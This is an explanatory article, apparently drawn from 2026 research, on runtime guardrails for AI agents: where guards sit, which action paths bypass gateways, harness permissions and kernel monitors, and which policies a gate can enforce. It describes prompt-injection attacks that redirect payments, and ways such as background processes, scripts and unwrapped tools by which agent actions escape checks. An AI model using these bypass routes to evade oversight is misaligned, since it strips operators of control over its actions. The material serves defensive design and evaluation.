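# Choosing runtime guardrails for AI agents: tool-call mediation, behavioural monitoring and layered guards

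## What is a runtime guardrail, and where in an agent can it sit?

A runtime guardrail, or guard, inspects an AI agent's actions as it runs and can allow, block, change, escalate or report them. Agents send email, move money, edit files and call other organisations' systems, so their errors can do far more harm than a wrong answer on a screen. Developers try to reduce such errors before release by training and testing the model, and a guard adds a check on the live system.

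The word "guardrail" also has narrower uses. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theoretical paper from Carnegie Mellon University, uses it only for monitors that inspect a proposed action and block, rewrite or escalate it before it executes. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026), a framework for measuring which actions such mechanisms check, uses it for filters on the text that enters and leaves a model, and calls the wider family "runtime controls". The broad sense suits an organisation choosing between guardrails, because a policy engine that refuses actions and a log analyser that raises alerts are often alternative ways to address the same risk.

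### One turn of the loop

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can take actions. This software, called the harness, reads the model's output, runs the tools and returns the results. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, uses the formula agent = model + harness, which articles from the software company LangChain popularised early in 2026. Definitions of "agent" remain unsettled. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, treats an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue goals on a user's behalf. For placing guards, the split between model and harness matters more than the exact definition, because the model only produces output and other software turns that output into effects.

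Anthropic's *How tool use works*, developer documentation for the Claude models, describes one turn. The application sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name and a schema that formally describes the arguments the tool accepts. If the model needs a tool, its response includes a request with the tool's name and arguments. The harness extracts the arguments, runs the operation and sends the output back. The model continues using that output, and the cycle repeats until the model responds without requesting a tool. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes essentially the same sequence for OpenAI's models.

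The request has no effect on the outside world until it is executed. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists what a harness may do between the request's arrival and its execution: check permissions, apply policy rules, validate the arguments or wait for a person's approval.

The request itself is a structured tool call. One that asks for a payment might look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "call_017",
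  "name": "transfer",
  "input": { "to": "acme-supplies", "amount": 200 }
}
```

The `id` lets the harness match the result to the request. The other fields identify the function and its arguments, so a short program can compare `amount` with a limit or look up `to` in a list. If the model had instead written that it would "settle what we owe Acme, and March as well", a program would first have to work out the number of payments, their amounts and the receiving account, and any method would sometimes get these wrong. Anthropic's rule of thumb for developers is that if they are writing a text-matching pattern to extract a decision from the model's prose, the decision should have been a tool call.

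OpenAI offers a strict mode in which calls reliably follow the schema. The schema fixes the form of the arguments but does little to restrict their content. An email's `body` is a string, so it can contain a confidential customer list and still be valid. A tool that runs shell commands may take a single `command` argument, which can hold a whole program. Software can therefore reliably identify which tool the model requested, and often the recipient and the amount, but the meaning of a long text field is as hard to check as ordinary prose.

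### An assistant that reads mail and makes payments

Ray uses one example throughout, an assistant with the tools `send_email(to, body)` and `transfer(to, amount)`. Under its three policies, the assistant must never email personal information to anyone not on an approved list, never transfer more than a set amount to any one recipient in a day, and send nothing after the user revokes its access. This section also assumes that the assistant can read the user's incoming mail, as most useful assistants of this kind would have to.

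An agent that reads email is exposed to prompt injection, in which text in the material it reads steers it into actions its user did not ask for. The attack works because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text with no dependable boundary between them, so an invoice from a stranger can contain a line that redirects a payment. For example, EchoLeak, a since-patched vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could let a crafted email expose sensitive data without any click by the user (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*).

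Suppose a message in the inbox leads the assistant to send three transfers of 300 each to an account the user has never paid, and the daily cap is 500 per recipient.

Tool-call mediation means checking each structured tool call against a policy before it executes. To enforce the cap, the guard keeps a running total for each recipient and day and permits a transfer only if the total plus the new amount stays within 500. It allows the first transfer but refuses the second and third, because either would bring the total to 600. The user loses 300 instead of 900. A guard that checked each amount separately against 500 would have allowed all three. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness with built-in policy checks. Its decision function takes the tool, the arguments, the current state of the running system and the policy in force, and returns "allow", "prompt" (ask a person) or "deny". The running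 total is part of the state. The harness also assembles its policy from several sources and puts hard safety checks ahead of ordinary rules, so that a broad permission cannot override a specific prohibition. The rule about revoked access would suit a hard check.

A program can check only part of the email policy in the same way. It can compare `to` with the approved list, but deciding whether `body` contains personal information depends on what the text means. For that, the guard needs a judge, which is a model that scores whether an action breaks a policy and can be wrong. Ray makes the same distinction and counts caps and revocation among the things software can check exactly.

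Behavioural monitoring evaluates an agent from the record of its actions, without access to its model or harness. For the assistant, that record might be the bank's transaction list and the mail server's log of sent messages. A rule, a statistical model or a person reviewing the list would flag three equal payments made to an unfamiliar account within minutes of each other. The money may have left the customer's account by then, but whoever receives the alert can still freeze the account or withdraw the assistant's credentials. Monitoring needs no cooperation from the assistant's developer, and it can detect a payment that never went through the `transfer` tool.

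Layered guards are several guards on the same agent, in sequence or at different places in the system. The user might combine the cap on transfers with a judge on outgoing email, a network rule that lets the assistant reach only the bank and the mail server, and an alert on unusual payments. Combined guards can still allow an action that one of them would block. In the system that *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) examines, one guard checks the proposed call before dispatch, and a sandbox, a restricted environment for running code, reacts when a running action tries to reach a resource. If the guard approves a network request that the sandbox would deny, the harness makes the request itself, outside the sandbox. Designers therefore need to decide which guard prevails when two disagree.

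### Enforcement points

An enforcement point is the place in a system where a guard sits. As Toyoda and colleagues note, the guard can check only the actions that pass through that point.

The harness is the enforcement point closest to the model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an organisation can register its own programs, called hooks, to run at fixed moments, according to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*. A `PreToolUse` hook runs before a tool call executes and receives the tool's name and input. If the hook returns "deny", the harness cancels the call and gives the model the reason. If it returns nothing, the call still goes through the normal permission process. Anthropic's example is a script that refuses any shell command containing `rm -rf`, which deletes a directory and everything in it. The script would miss `rm -r -f`, which does the same thing, because a structured tool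 call can contain free text that expresses the same command in different ways.

Many tools run outside the harness, on a tool server, which is a separate program that offers tools to the agent. The harness and server often communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. A gateway is a proxy between them that can inspect and refuse the calls routed through it. Since the protocol's July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each HTTP request carries the tool's name in a header, a short labelled part that precedes the content. A gateway can use the name to authorise calls without opening the content, which is enough to forbid `transfer` altogether. Enforcing the cap is harder because the recipient and the amount are normally in the content. A server's developer can mark individual arguments for copying into headers, but the MCP documentation advises against this for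 sensitive arguments, since any intermediary on the network can read headers. A gateway that enforces the cap will therefore usually have to parse the whole request.

The tool server can also enforce rules itself. MCP requires servers to validate their inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. A payment server is a sensible place to enforce the daily cap, because it can count every transfer that reaches it, whichever agent or harness made the request.

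A guard can also sit further out, in the operating system's kernel, the core that handles files, processes and network connections. There it can observe nearly everything the agent's programs do, but in less detail. Toyoda and colleagues point out that kernel-level records carry no payload content and include processes unrelated to the agent. A kernel-level guard could record that the assistant had opened a connection to the bank, but not that it had asked for 300.

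The Frontier Model Forum calls the harness a natural control point because agent actions pass through it, though this is true only of calls that the harness dispatches. Toyoda and colleagues distinguish 15 action paths, or routes from a model's decision to its effect, and some of them bypass the harness's checks. For example, a background process can keep running after the call that started it has ended, without a new call for the harness to check.

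### Prevention, detection and error

A guard prevents an effect when it decides before the effect occurs, and detects it when it reports during or after. In Claude Code, a `PreToolUse` hook can prevent a tool call, whereas a `PostToolUse` hook runs after the call has succeeded and can only detect. Prevention is still possible after a command has started. For example, a sandbox may refuse a connection that a running program tries to open. Detection can also limit the damage, since someone who acts quickly enough on an alert about one fraudulent payment can stop the next.

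Whether a guard can prevent misuse of a tool or only detect it can depend on where the tool runs. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the customer's application usually learns of a call only after it is complete. A guard inside that application can therefore detect misuse of these tools but usually cannot prevent it.

Guards make two kinds of error. A miss lets through an action that violates the policy, and a false block stops an action that the policy permits. If the guard only reports actions, the second error is a false alarm. The miss rate is the share of violating actions that get through, and the false-block rate is the share of permitted actions that the guard stops. Ray models a judge as a score $s$ with a threshold $\theta$, and the judge flags an action when $s \geq \theta$. The false-alarm rate is then $\alpha = P(\text{flag}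 \mid \text{permitted})$, and the miss rate is $\beta = P(\text{no flag} \mid \text{violating})$. Raising the threshold reduces false blocks but increases misses.

The two rates are easy to misread because the false-block rate is a share of permitted emails, while the miss rate is a share of violating ones. If the assistant writes 1,000 permitted emails and 5 violating ones in a month, a judge with a 2% false-block rate and a 20% miss rate will block about 20 permitted emails and let about 1 violating email through.

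For the transfer cap, both error rates can be zero if the guard's totals and clock are correct. The first payment of 300 still went to the attacker, but it does not count as a miss because it broke no rule. Three payments to three different accounts would not count as misses either, although they would have cost the user the full 900. Error rates measure how faithfully a guard applies its policy, so they do not show whether the policy is too loose.

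### Three levels of access

Where an organisation can place a guardrail depends on which parts of the agent it controls. The Frontier Model Forum says the same about agent security in general, and recommends that guidance address each party according to the layers it controls. For runtime guards, it is enough to distinguish three levels of access.

At the first level, the organisation runs the harness. It can place its own code between the model's request and the tool's execution, and choose which tool servers and gateways to use. Someone else may have written the harness. In Claude Code, for example, an organisation's administrators can install hooks that individual users cannot switch off.

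At the second level, a provider runs the harness and offers hooks or settings. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for building agents, the service sends the details of each planned tool call to a security system, which allows or blocks the call before it runs (Microsoft, 2026). Customers can connect their own external security system, but Microsoft decides when that system is consulted and what information it receives. A product's level can also depend on where it runs. When Claude Code runs in a cloud session instead of on a user's machine, it does not read the settings file on that machine, so hooks that exist only there do not run.

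At the third level, the agent is closed, and the organisation can see only the agent's effects and whatever logs the provider exports. If the mail-and-payments assistant were closed in this way, its user could not inspect a call to `transfer` before it executed, so monitoring would be the main option. Some prevention may still be possible where the agent acts through a system the organisation controls. For example, the organisation's own mail server could hold a suspicious message regardless of who or what wrote it.

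## Which of an agent's actions can each kind of guard check?

An organisation can place a guard only where it has access to the agent, and the placement limits which actions the guard can check. Suppose the mail-and-payments assistant can also run scripts. A gateway in front of the payment server checks every `transfer` call that the harness sends through it. But a script with the bank credentials can make the same payment over its own connection, bypassing the gateway.

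Developers can misjudge how much of an agent's behaviour their guard covers. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a tool-call gateway inside an operating-system kernel. The paper's first version claimed that all 123 of the system's paths passed through the gateway. The revised version withdraws this claim because programs can call the kernel directly through six paths that bypass the gateway.

guardscope offers a way to test such claims. Toyoda and colleagues first worked out which of 15 action paths a guard should be able to check from each of eight placements. They then ran a fixed set of actions through real products and compared the products' own logs with a record taken from the kernel.

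### Fifteen action paths

The team collected the paths by tracing how actions take effect in existing harnesses, and refined the list in discussion with two language models. Four of the paths are calls to tool servers. In the first three, the harness sends the call over HTTP, over stdio (the input and output pipes of a server it has started as a child process), or over another local channel such as a Unix-domain socket. In the fourth, the call is nested inside another, because the code of a tool in the harness calls a tool server.

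An agent's action can stay within the harness process in two ways. A tool can run there and change only data in memory, or the process can open a file or network socket itself, without a separate call that its permission system could inspect.

Three more paths involve other programs. A subprocess, such as a shell command, starts and finishes within one tool call. A background process keeps running after the call returns. The harness can also hand a job to a scheduler or a container runtime, which runs it later, outside the harness's process tree.

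Two paths use network access. The harness or a subprocess can open a direct connection without making a tool-server call, for example with the download program `curl`. It can also contact a helper program on the same machine, which either acts locally or relays the request outside the machine.

The remaining four have little in common. An agent can delegate work to a sub-agent. A harness can act on the model's text without any tool call, as the coding agent Aider does when it extracts file edits from the response. A harness can also use a tool protocol for something other than a tool call, such as reading a document that an MCP server offers. A tool server can send a request to the harness, for instance to ask the user for information.

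This list may be incomplete. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), which proposes a gate for agent actions, sorts them by what they change: files, processes, network services, code repositories, the agent's stored memory and the work of other agents. Memory has no separate path in guardscope, although a change to it would normally use one of the listed paths, such as a file write. The gate protects a whole deployment only if every route to these effects passes through it, and the paper claims no guarantee for routes outside it.

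### Eight placements and three outcomes

The baseline placement in guardscope is a harness with no guard. Three other placements use a gateway. The simplest routes calls to HTTP tool servers through the gateway and leaves the agent's other network traffic unrestricted. A stricter version adds a network rule that blocks direct outgoing connections. The strictest also routes the local tool servers through the gateway.

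Three more placements are in the harness: its own permission system, that system combined with a gateway, and a separate policy engine that runs inside the harness process. The eighth placement is the operating-system kernel. A guard there attaches to system calls, the requests by which programs ask the kernel to open files, start processes or use the network. It usually does this with eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs at chosen points in the kernel.

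For each path and placement there are three main outcomes. An action counts as checked if it crosses the enforcement point, where the guard can apply its policy. It counts as bypassed if it takes effect without crossing that point, and as prevented if something outside the policy blocks it. For example, if the assistant's script tries to connect to the bank and a network rule refuses every direct connection, the action is prevented. The rule blocks the connection without any check on whether the payment is allowed, so a legitimate payment by the same script would fail too.

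A fourth label, "conditional", covers cases that depend on how the organisation has connected the system's parts. For example, a gateway checks a wrapped call only if the outer tool sends the inner call through the gateway. The table gives the derived outcomes for four of the placements and the paths most likely to matter in practice.

| Action path | Gateway for HTTP tool servers | Gateway for all tool servers, direct connections refused | Harness permissions | Kernel |
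|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-server call over HTTP | checked | checked | checked | checked |
| Tool-server call over stdio | bypassed | checked | checked | checked |
| In-process tool, effect in memory only | bypassed | bypassed | checked | bypassed |
| Subprocess within a tool call | bypassed | bypassed | checked | checked |
| Direct network connection | bypassed | prevented | bypassed | checked |
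| File or socket operation by the harness process | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Background process | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Paths checked unconditionally, out of 15 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 13 |

Five paths bypass every guard placed outside the kernel: file and socket operations by the harness process, contact with a local helper program, jobs handed to a scheduler, background processes, and requests from a tool server back into the harness. A kernel guard should be able to check all of these except scheduled jobs, which it catches only if their eventual execution passes a point it monitors.

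The totals count kinds of path, and an agent may use very few of them. If the assistant has only `send_email` and `transfer`, both on an HTTP tool server, and cannot run code, a gateway that covers one path in fifteen may check nearly everything it does. A coding agent with a shell can use most of the paths within hours. This difference matters for existing products because Toyoda and colleagues found that most of them use placements that cover fewer paths, with gateways the largest group. The team based most of this survey on documentation and source code, and ran only a few of the systems.

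One of their examples also understates what the harness can check. They list Claude Code's Read, Write and Edit tools as file operations by the harness process, which bypass the harness's permissions in their matrix. But according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code evaluates its permission rules before any tool runs, including Read and Edit, so these tools belong with the calls that the harness checks. The derived result still applies to code in the harness process that opens a file without going through the permission system.

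Claude Code also shows that two ways of reaching the same file can need different guards. Its sandbox restricts shell commands and the programs they start, while its permission rules govern the built-in file tools and decide whether a shell command may start. The University of Vermont's guide *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns that the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything the agent reads. A sandbox rule that hides a folder does not stop the Read tool from opening files in it. A permission rule that blocks the folder is safer, because Claude Code merges paths from the permission rules into the sandbox's configuration.

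### What a guard can read at each placement

Guards that cover more of an agent's actions get less readable detail about each one. guardscope gives the example of a call to `read_file` with the path `/data/r.txt`. A gateway receives the whole request, including the tool's name, the path and the transport headers. The harness has the tool's name, the path and the session in which the model made the call. An in-process policy engine receives the path as a typed value, without the tool's name or the session. At the kernel, the call appears as an `openat` operation on `/data/r.txt` by a particular process with a particular parent.

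Little important information is lost for a file, because a rule against opening `/data/r.txt` works at any of these points. Much more is lost for a payment, because the recipient and amount are encrypted. A kernel guard can therefore refuse connections to unknown servers but cannot enforce the assistant's daily cap.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for systems that check agent actions, compares placements in a similar way. It rates each placement on resistance to bypass and on how much of an action's meaning the guard can read. Code built into the agent rates medium on resistance and very high on meaning, a gateway rates high on both, and the kernel rates very high on resistance and low on meaning. These ratings are the specification's judgements, not measurements, but they point to the same trade-off.

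The specification also notes that a gateway receives the call to `transfer`, with a recipient and an amount, but normally neither the user's original instruction nor the model's reasoning. The gateway therefore can't distinguish a payment of 200 to Acme that the user requested from one prompted by a stranger's email. Code inside the harness can compare the payment with the user's instruction, but a gateway can do so only if the harness passes that instruction along. Under *AARM*, a kernel guard alone does not meet the specification, because some of the required decisions depend on earlier actions in the session and on what the user wanted.

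A low-level guard can recover some detail by decrypting traffic. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a guard that receives system calls from the kernel before they execute and also runs a proxy that intercepts encrypted web traffic. The proxy obtains the method, address and body of each HTTPS request, which could include the amount of a payment. For raw TCP connections, which need not carry web requests, the model that decides on the action receives only the destination's host and port. Claude Code's sandbox also sends network traffic through a proxy, but by default this proxy decides based on the requested hostname, without decrypting the traffic.

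A check on a subprocess loses detail in another way. The harness approves a shell command as a single tool call, and if the command is `python report.py`, the call contains the script's name but not what the script will do. The outcome still counts as "checked". In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects enforcement. They took 38 rules from the instruction files of 15 code repositories and had a coding agent generate three violations of each. In the first, a tool call broke the rule directly. In the second, the agent wrote a script and then ran it. In the third, the forbidden effect was inside a file whose entry point looked harmless.

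Three guards that work on tool calls did about as well as the rest on the direct violations, but their success rate fell to nearly zero on the hidden ones. One used a language model to judge each call, another matched text patterns, and the third tracked the flow of information between calls. Zheng and colleagues built the benchmark to evaluate their own kernel-level tool, so they had reason to include cases that favour it. Even so, the guards failed because they work on tool calls, and the text that would have revealed the violation was not in the call.

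### What the products checked in the test runs

To test the matrix, Toyoda and colleagues replayed the same 15 actions on every placement. They used no language model, so differences between runs could not come from an agent choosing different actions. Seven were tool calls over HTTP or stdio, and the other eight actions wrote files, started processes, accessed credentials or opened direct network connections.

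The team tested all eight placements with Pi, an agent harness, and repeated the plain HTTP gateway test with a second harness, OpenClaw. They used Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit as the gateway, and tested the simplest placement again with a separate product, agentgateway. The harness placements used Pi's own permission system and policy engine. For the kernel, the team used ActPlane, the tool by Zheng and colleagues and the only kernel-level guard in their survey.

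A sensor called Tracee recorded what happened in the kernel during each run, and guardscope compares the guard's log with that record. If the record shows an action but the log contains no decision about it, the action bypassed the guard. If the log contains a denial, guardscope accepts it only if the record shows no trace of the action. Before each run, the guard had to deny an action that its policy forbids and log the denial. Without this step, guardscope would have reported false bypasses when a guard was still starting up.

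Below the kernel, the results matched the derived outcomes for the actions tested. The plain gateway recorded decisions only on HTTP tool calls. The network rule also stopped the two direct connections, and routing local servers through the gateway brought the stdio calls under its policy. The harness placements checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions bypassed them in every run, even when a gateway supplemented the harness's permissions. OpenClaw gave the same counts as Pi on the one placement where the team tried both.

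In the kernel, ActPlane checked seven actions, allowing six and denying one, and missed eight. The missed actions included all seven tool calls, although the matrix marks calls over both HTTP and stdio as checked from the kernel. Toyoda and colleagues explain the difference by treating the kernel column as an upper limit. A guard in the kernel could observe these calls, but a particular product observes only what passes through its hooks, the points where it attaches to the kernel.

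The eighth miss was a message sent over UDP, a protocol that lets a program send data without first opening a connection. Zheng and colleagues list hooks for starting programs, for opening, reading, writing and deleting files, for network connections, and for the creation and exit of processes, but none for sending a message, which would explain the miss. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a study of controls in agent frameworks, describes another kernel guard that hooks both connecting and sending, so it could refuse such a message. However, that guard does not cover files, communication between local programs or shared memory. A buyer can therefore learn little about what a guard checks from the label "kernel-level" without the supplier's list of hooks.

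ActPlane's programs loaded on only one of the three kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried. On that version, they ran ActPlane in a mode that lets it observe an operation or kill the process responsible for it. In the only denial, ActPlane killed a subprocess as it started.

### The subprocess result

One result seems to contradict the matrix. According to the derived outcomes, the harness placements check subprocesses, but in the runs every process start bypassed the harness guards.

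Toyoda and colleagues report that the 15 actions covered only four of the 15 paths: tool calls over HTTP, tool calls over stdio, operations by the harness process itself, and direct network connections. Since subprocesses within a tool call are not among the four, the harness process probably started the workload's processes directly, with no tool call for the permission system to examine. Toyoda and colleagues do not say this outright, and their description of the harness path mentions files and sockets but not processes.

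On this reading, the matrix and the runs are consistent, but the runs provide no evidence about subprocesses. If the process starts were ordinary subprocesses, the derived result would be wrong for all three harness placements. An organisation that relies on the harness to approve shell commands should test this case itself. It can have the agent start one process through the normal shell tool and another from code already running in the harness, then check which of them appear in the guard's log.

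### Combining placements

Adding a gateway to the harness's permission system lets an organisation read more about each HTTP tool call. It can read the session from the harness and the request, as it travels to the server, from the gateway. The harness already checks these calls, so the gateway doesn't control any new paths. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining guards placed below the kernel provides more detail to read but doesn't cover more paths.

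The conclusion holds for the five paths that bypass all of these placements. A background process that bypasses both the harness's check and the gateway will still do so when the two are installed together. But the conclusion is too strong as a general rule. Adding a network rule to harness permissions would stop direct connections, which the harness alone misses. The matrix also marks wrapped tool calls as bypassed when harness and gateway are combined, although it lists a gateway alone as able to check some of them. Adding a permission system should not remove that ability.

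A harness guard and a kernel guard complement each other better. In principle, the kernel guard misses only tools whose effects stay in memory, and the harness guard checks those. In tests, harness permissions checked the seven tool calls and ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions, leaving only the UDP message unchecked by either. But the team tested the two guards only in separate runs, and a combined system could still miss actions if the guards conflict.

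Even if a combination of guards covered every action, it would have less information about some actions than others. In the example of the script that pays the bank, the kernel guard would detect the connection and the harness guard would detect the command that started the script, but neither would have the payment amount.

### Checked actions and correct decisions

The measurements support only a narrow claim about a guard's position, because 11 of the 15 paths, including every one with a conditional outcome, were assessed by analysis alone. The actions were also fixed in advance, so the runs cannot show how often a working agent would take each path, or how readily an agent under attack would find an unguarded one. *Stop Means Stop* notes that a guard that works by wrapping tools can be bypassed through a single unwrapped tool. Against an adversary, whether any useful path remains open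 therefore matters more than how many paths are checked.

guardscope also does not measure whether a guard makes the right decision. In its terms, an action counts as checked if it reaches the enforcement point, even if the policy there is badly written. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, which covers the toolkit that served as the gateway in the runs, describes an extreme case. If a developer installs the toolkit but forgets to load any policies, the default is to allow every action, while the dashboard still shows the agent as governed. In such a deployment, a payment of any size could pass the enforcement point and leave a record of an "allow" decision.

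The toolkit's log also records what the agent attempted and whether the guard allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded. To avoid relying on the dashboard or the log alone, an organisation can send an action that the policy must refuse, as guardscope does before each run, and then check the target system to confirm that nothing happened. For the assistant, that could mean attempting a transfer above the daily cap to a test account, then checking the account's balance.

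## What can a check on structured tool calls guarantee?

A program at an enforcement point can compare each structured tool call that reaches it with written rules before the tool runs. Even if an attacker has persuaded the model that a payment is urgent and authorised, the program refuses any payment over the limit. Training the model cannot give the same assurance. However, the check covers only what the rules express, and it depends on the information the program has about the call and the agent's earlier actions.

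### One decision, step by step

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents the Open Agent Passport, an open specification for checks of this kind, along with a working implementation. Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops and runs the implementation. The check attaches to a hook in the harness, such as Claude Code's `PreToolUse`.

The check relies on two documents. The passport is a signed record that identifies the agent and lists what it may do, with limits. A policy pack holds the rules for one kind of action, such as payments. Uchibeke's example passport sets limits of 5,000 dollars per transaction and 25,000 per day. When the assistant requests `transfer(to, amount)`, the program works through these steps:

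1. It denies the call if the passport is not active, for example because it has expired.
2. It denies the call if the passport does not list the capability that the call needs, here making payments.
3. It looks up the policy pack for payments and denies the call if there is none.
4. It compares the passport's assurance level with the minimum in the pack, and denies the call if the level is too low. The levels run from an unverified self-declaration to verified financial records.
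5. It goes through the pack's rules. Each rule pairs a condition, such as "the amount exceeds the per-transaction limit", with a denial code. If a condition is true, the program denies the call and returns the code.
6. If the passport requires approval, it escalates the call to a person.
7. Otherwise it allows the call.

A transfer of 6,000 dollars fails at step 5, while a transfer of 4,000 dollars to a permitted recipient reaches the last two steps. The program signs a record of every call and the resulting decision. Step 6 is specified but not yet implemented, so organisations that want a person to approve payments have to build that into their own application.

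No language model takes part in the decision, so the same inputs always give the same answer. The rules can only compare numbers and test whether a value is in a list, so the check always finishes, and its running time grows only with the number of rules, typically three to eight. Over 1,000 requests, APort's servers took a median of 53 milliseconds per decision, excluding network time. Running the check locally took 174 milliseconds, because each decision started a new Python process.

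### Failing closed

Several of these steps deny the call because something is missing. The specification also requires a denial when the policy service does not respond, which is known as failing closed. A guard that fails open lets calls through unchecked during an outage. Operators of the Passport can choose to fail open during development or migration, and the log records that choice. Failing closed reduces availability, since every agent that depends on the policy service stops working when the service is down.

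Missing information can also make a rule give the wrong result. Suppose a rule permits a payment if the recipient is not on a list of blocked accounts, and the program cannot read the list. A careless implementation would find no match and allow the payment. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that avoids this mistake by distinguishing between a condition that is false and one that it cannot evaluate. The guard allows a call only if every relevant part of the policy evaluates without error.

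The same strictness can stop legitimate work. In one of the team's experiments, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, 72 of them because of a fault in how the connecting software handled prices. In the medical part of another experiment, the guard denied the call that registers a patient. Most later calls then failed because they referred to the unregistered patient, and the agents completed only 0.3% of the legitimate tasks.

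### Rules about earlier calls

The seven steps allow a transfer of 5,000 dollars and would allow ten in a row, for a total of twice the daily cap in the example passport. The passport has a field for the cap, but the published algorithm applies its rules only to the current call's parameters and the passport's limits, neither of which includes the amount already spent. Uchibeke acknowledges that version 1.0 evaluates each call independently, and the version 1.1 draft adds totals over a moving time window.

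A guard that keeps a running total also has to count payments that are still in progress. Suppose the assistant has spent 20,000 dollars of a 25,000-dollar cap and requests two transfers of 4,000 at almost the same moment. If the guard updates the total only when the bank confirms a payment, it will allow both and exceed the cap by 3,000. LeanGuard avoids this by recording a reservation before the tool runs. If the connection drops and nobody knows whether the payment went through, the reservation still counts against the cap.

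Other harmful sequences do not involve a total. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then emails someone outside the organisation. Each action may be harmless on its own, but together they can leak confidential data. Access rights cannot forbid the combination, because they grant or withhold each type of action regardless of what the agent has done before. Removing permission to read the database or to send email would prevent the leak, but would also stop the legitimate work that needs that permission.

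Their solution is to make the policy a function of the path so far, meaning the sequence of steps that the agent has completed:

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \to [0,1]$$

Here $A$ is the agent's identity, $P_i$ is its path up to step $i$, $s^*$ is the action it proposes next, and $\Sigma$ is a record shared across the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the proposed action violates policy $j$. Access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and always returns 0 or 1.

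One of their example policies addresses the leak. The guard labels each data source with a sensitivity level and records the highest level the agent has accessed. If the agent then tries to send data outside the organisation, the policy returns a score equal to that level divided by the maximum level. For example, after the assistant has read a file at level 3 of 4, any external email scores 0.75. The organisation decides which scores lead to a block or a request for approval. The guard stores only one number for this policy, so long paths do not slow it down. But the policy does not check whether the email contains anything from the file, so a lunch invitation would score the same as a copy of the customer list.

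The shared record matters when several agents work together. Suppose a bank must keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals from its traders. An advisory agent could read deal data and then delegate a task to a trading agent. Each agent's actions might be allowed on their own, so the guard has to check them together.

Kaptein and colleagues also combine the policies into one score, $v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$, which they describe as the probability that the action violates at least one policy. This is correct only if the violations are independent. If two policies each return 0.5 because of the same confidential file, the formula gives 0.75, although the true probability may be 0.5. The formula is correct when every policy returns 0 or 1, as in most of their examples. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and two of its authors list an affiliation with the company Kyvvu.

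Some experimental evidence supports guards that take an agent's earlier actions into account. In *AIRGuard*, Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe a guard that keeps a ledger of these actions and becomes stricter when it detects a dangerous pattern, such as reading a secret and then sending data over the network. They tested it on AgentTrap, a benchmark of 91 attacks delivered through the files and helper programs that an agent uses. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent's model, the guard reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 36.3% to 5.5%. AIRGuard also checks where instructions came from and what each action is likely to do, so these figures do not show how much the ledger contributed.

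### Which policies a gate can enforce

A guard with more memory can enforce more policies, but no amount of memory lets it enforce all of them. Ray proves which policies a gate can enforce if it must decide on each action before the action takes effect and cannot undo it afterwards.

The proof sets two requirements. First, the actions that take effect must never break the policy, whatever the agent proposes. Second, if all the agent's proposals comply with the policy, the gate must let them through unchanged. A gate that blocks everything meets only the first requirement.

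A gate can meet both requirements for exactly those policies whose violations it can recognise as they happen. Every violation must occur at a definite point, after which no action can remedy it. Computer scientists call a policy with this feature a safety property. The gate must also be able to identify that point from the actions that have already taken effect, the proposed action and any other facts it receives.

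One direction of the proof is straightforward, because a gate that can recognise the point of violation can refuse the action that would reach it. For the other direction, suppose a forbidden sequence has no such point. Then at every step, some continuation would still comply with the policy. The gate can't predict which continuation will follow and must not block a compliant one, so it has to allow each action and ends up allowing the whole forbidden sequence.

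The table applies this result to policies that an organisation might want for the mail-and-payments assistant.

| Policy | What the gate needs to know | Can the gate enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer above 5,000 dollars | The amount in the call | Yes |
| No more than 25,000 dollars in a day | The running total and the correct date | Yes |
| No messages after the user revokes access | Whether the user has revoked access | Yes |
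| No external email after reading a confidential file | Earlier reads and each file's label | Yes, if the labels are correct |
| No personal data to unapproved recipients | Whether the text contains personal data | Only as reliably as a judge can tell |
| Every payment eventually receives a confirmation | What will happen later | No |

The spending cap qualifies because the violation occurs at the transfer that takes the total above the limit. The confirmation policy does not qualify, because the confirmation for a payment could still arrive later, so the policy has never definitely failed. The gate must either allow a payment that may never be confirmed or block one that might have been.

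Holding the payment until the confirmation arrived would solve the problem, but Ray's gate has to respond before the agent continues. An organisation can often rewrite the policy instead. The gate can enforce "no payment without a prior confirmation", because a payment without one breaks the rule immediately. It can also enforce "no further payments until the last one has been confirmed", although it cannot make the confirmation arrive.

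The only reason the gate can't guarantee the rule about personal data is that it relies on a judge that can make mistakes. Any violation happens at a definite point, when the email is sent, so a gate that was correctly told whether each message broke the rule could enforce it perfectly.

A simple program used in place of the judge can still make errors. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a guard that extracts all the text from a tool call's arguments, including text in deeply nested structures, and compares it with 22 attack patterns. These cover attacks such as SQL injection, in which an attacker slips extra commands into a database query. The guard then applies the organisation's own policies, and it can allow the call, block it or hold it for a person to review. The pattern search gives the same answer every time, but a match only suggests that the query is malicious. Aegis wrongly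 stopped ordinary queries that used the word "OR" because one of its patterns looks for that word.

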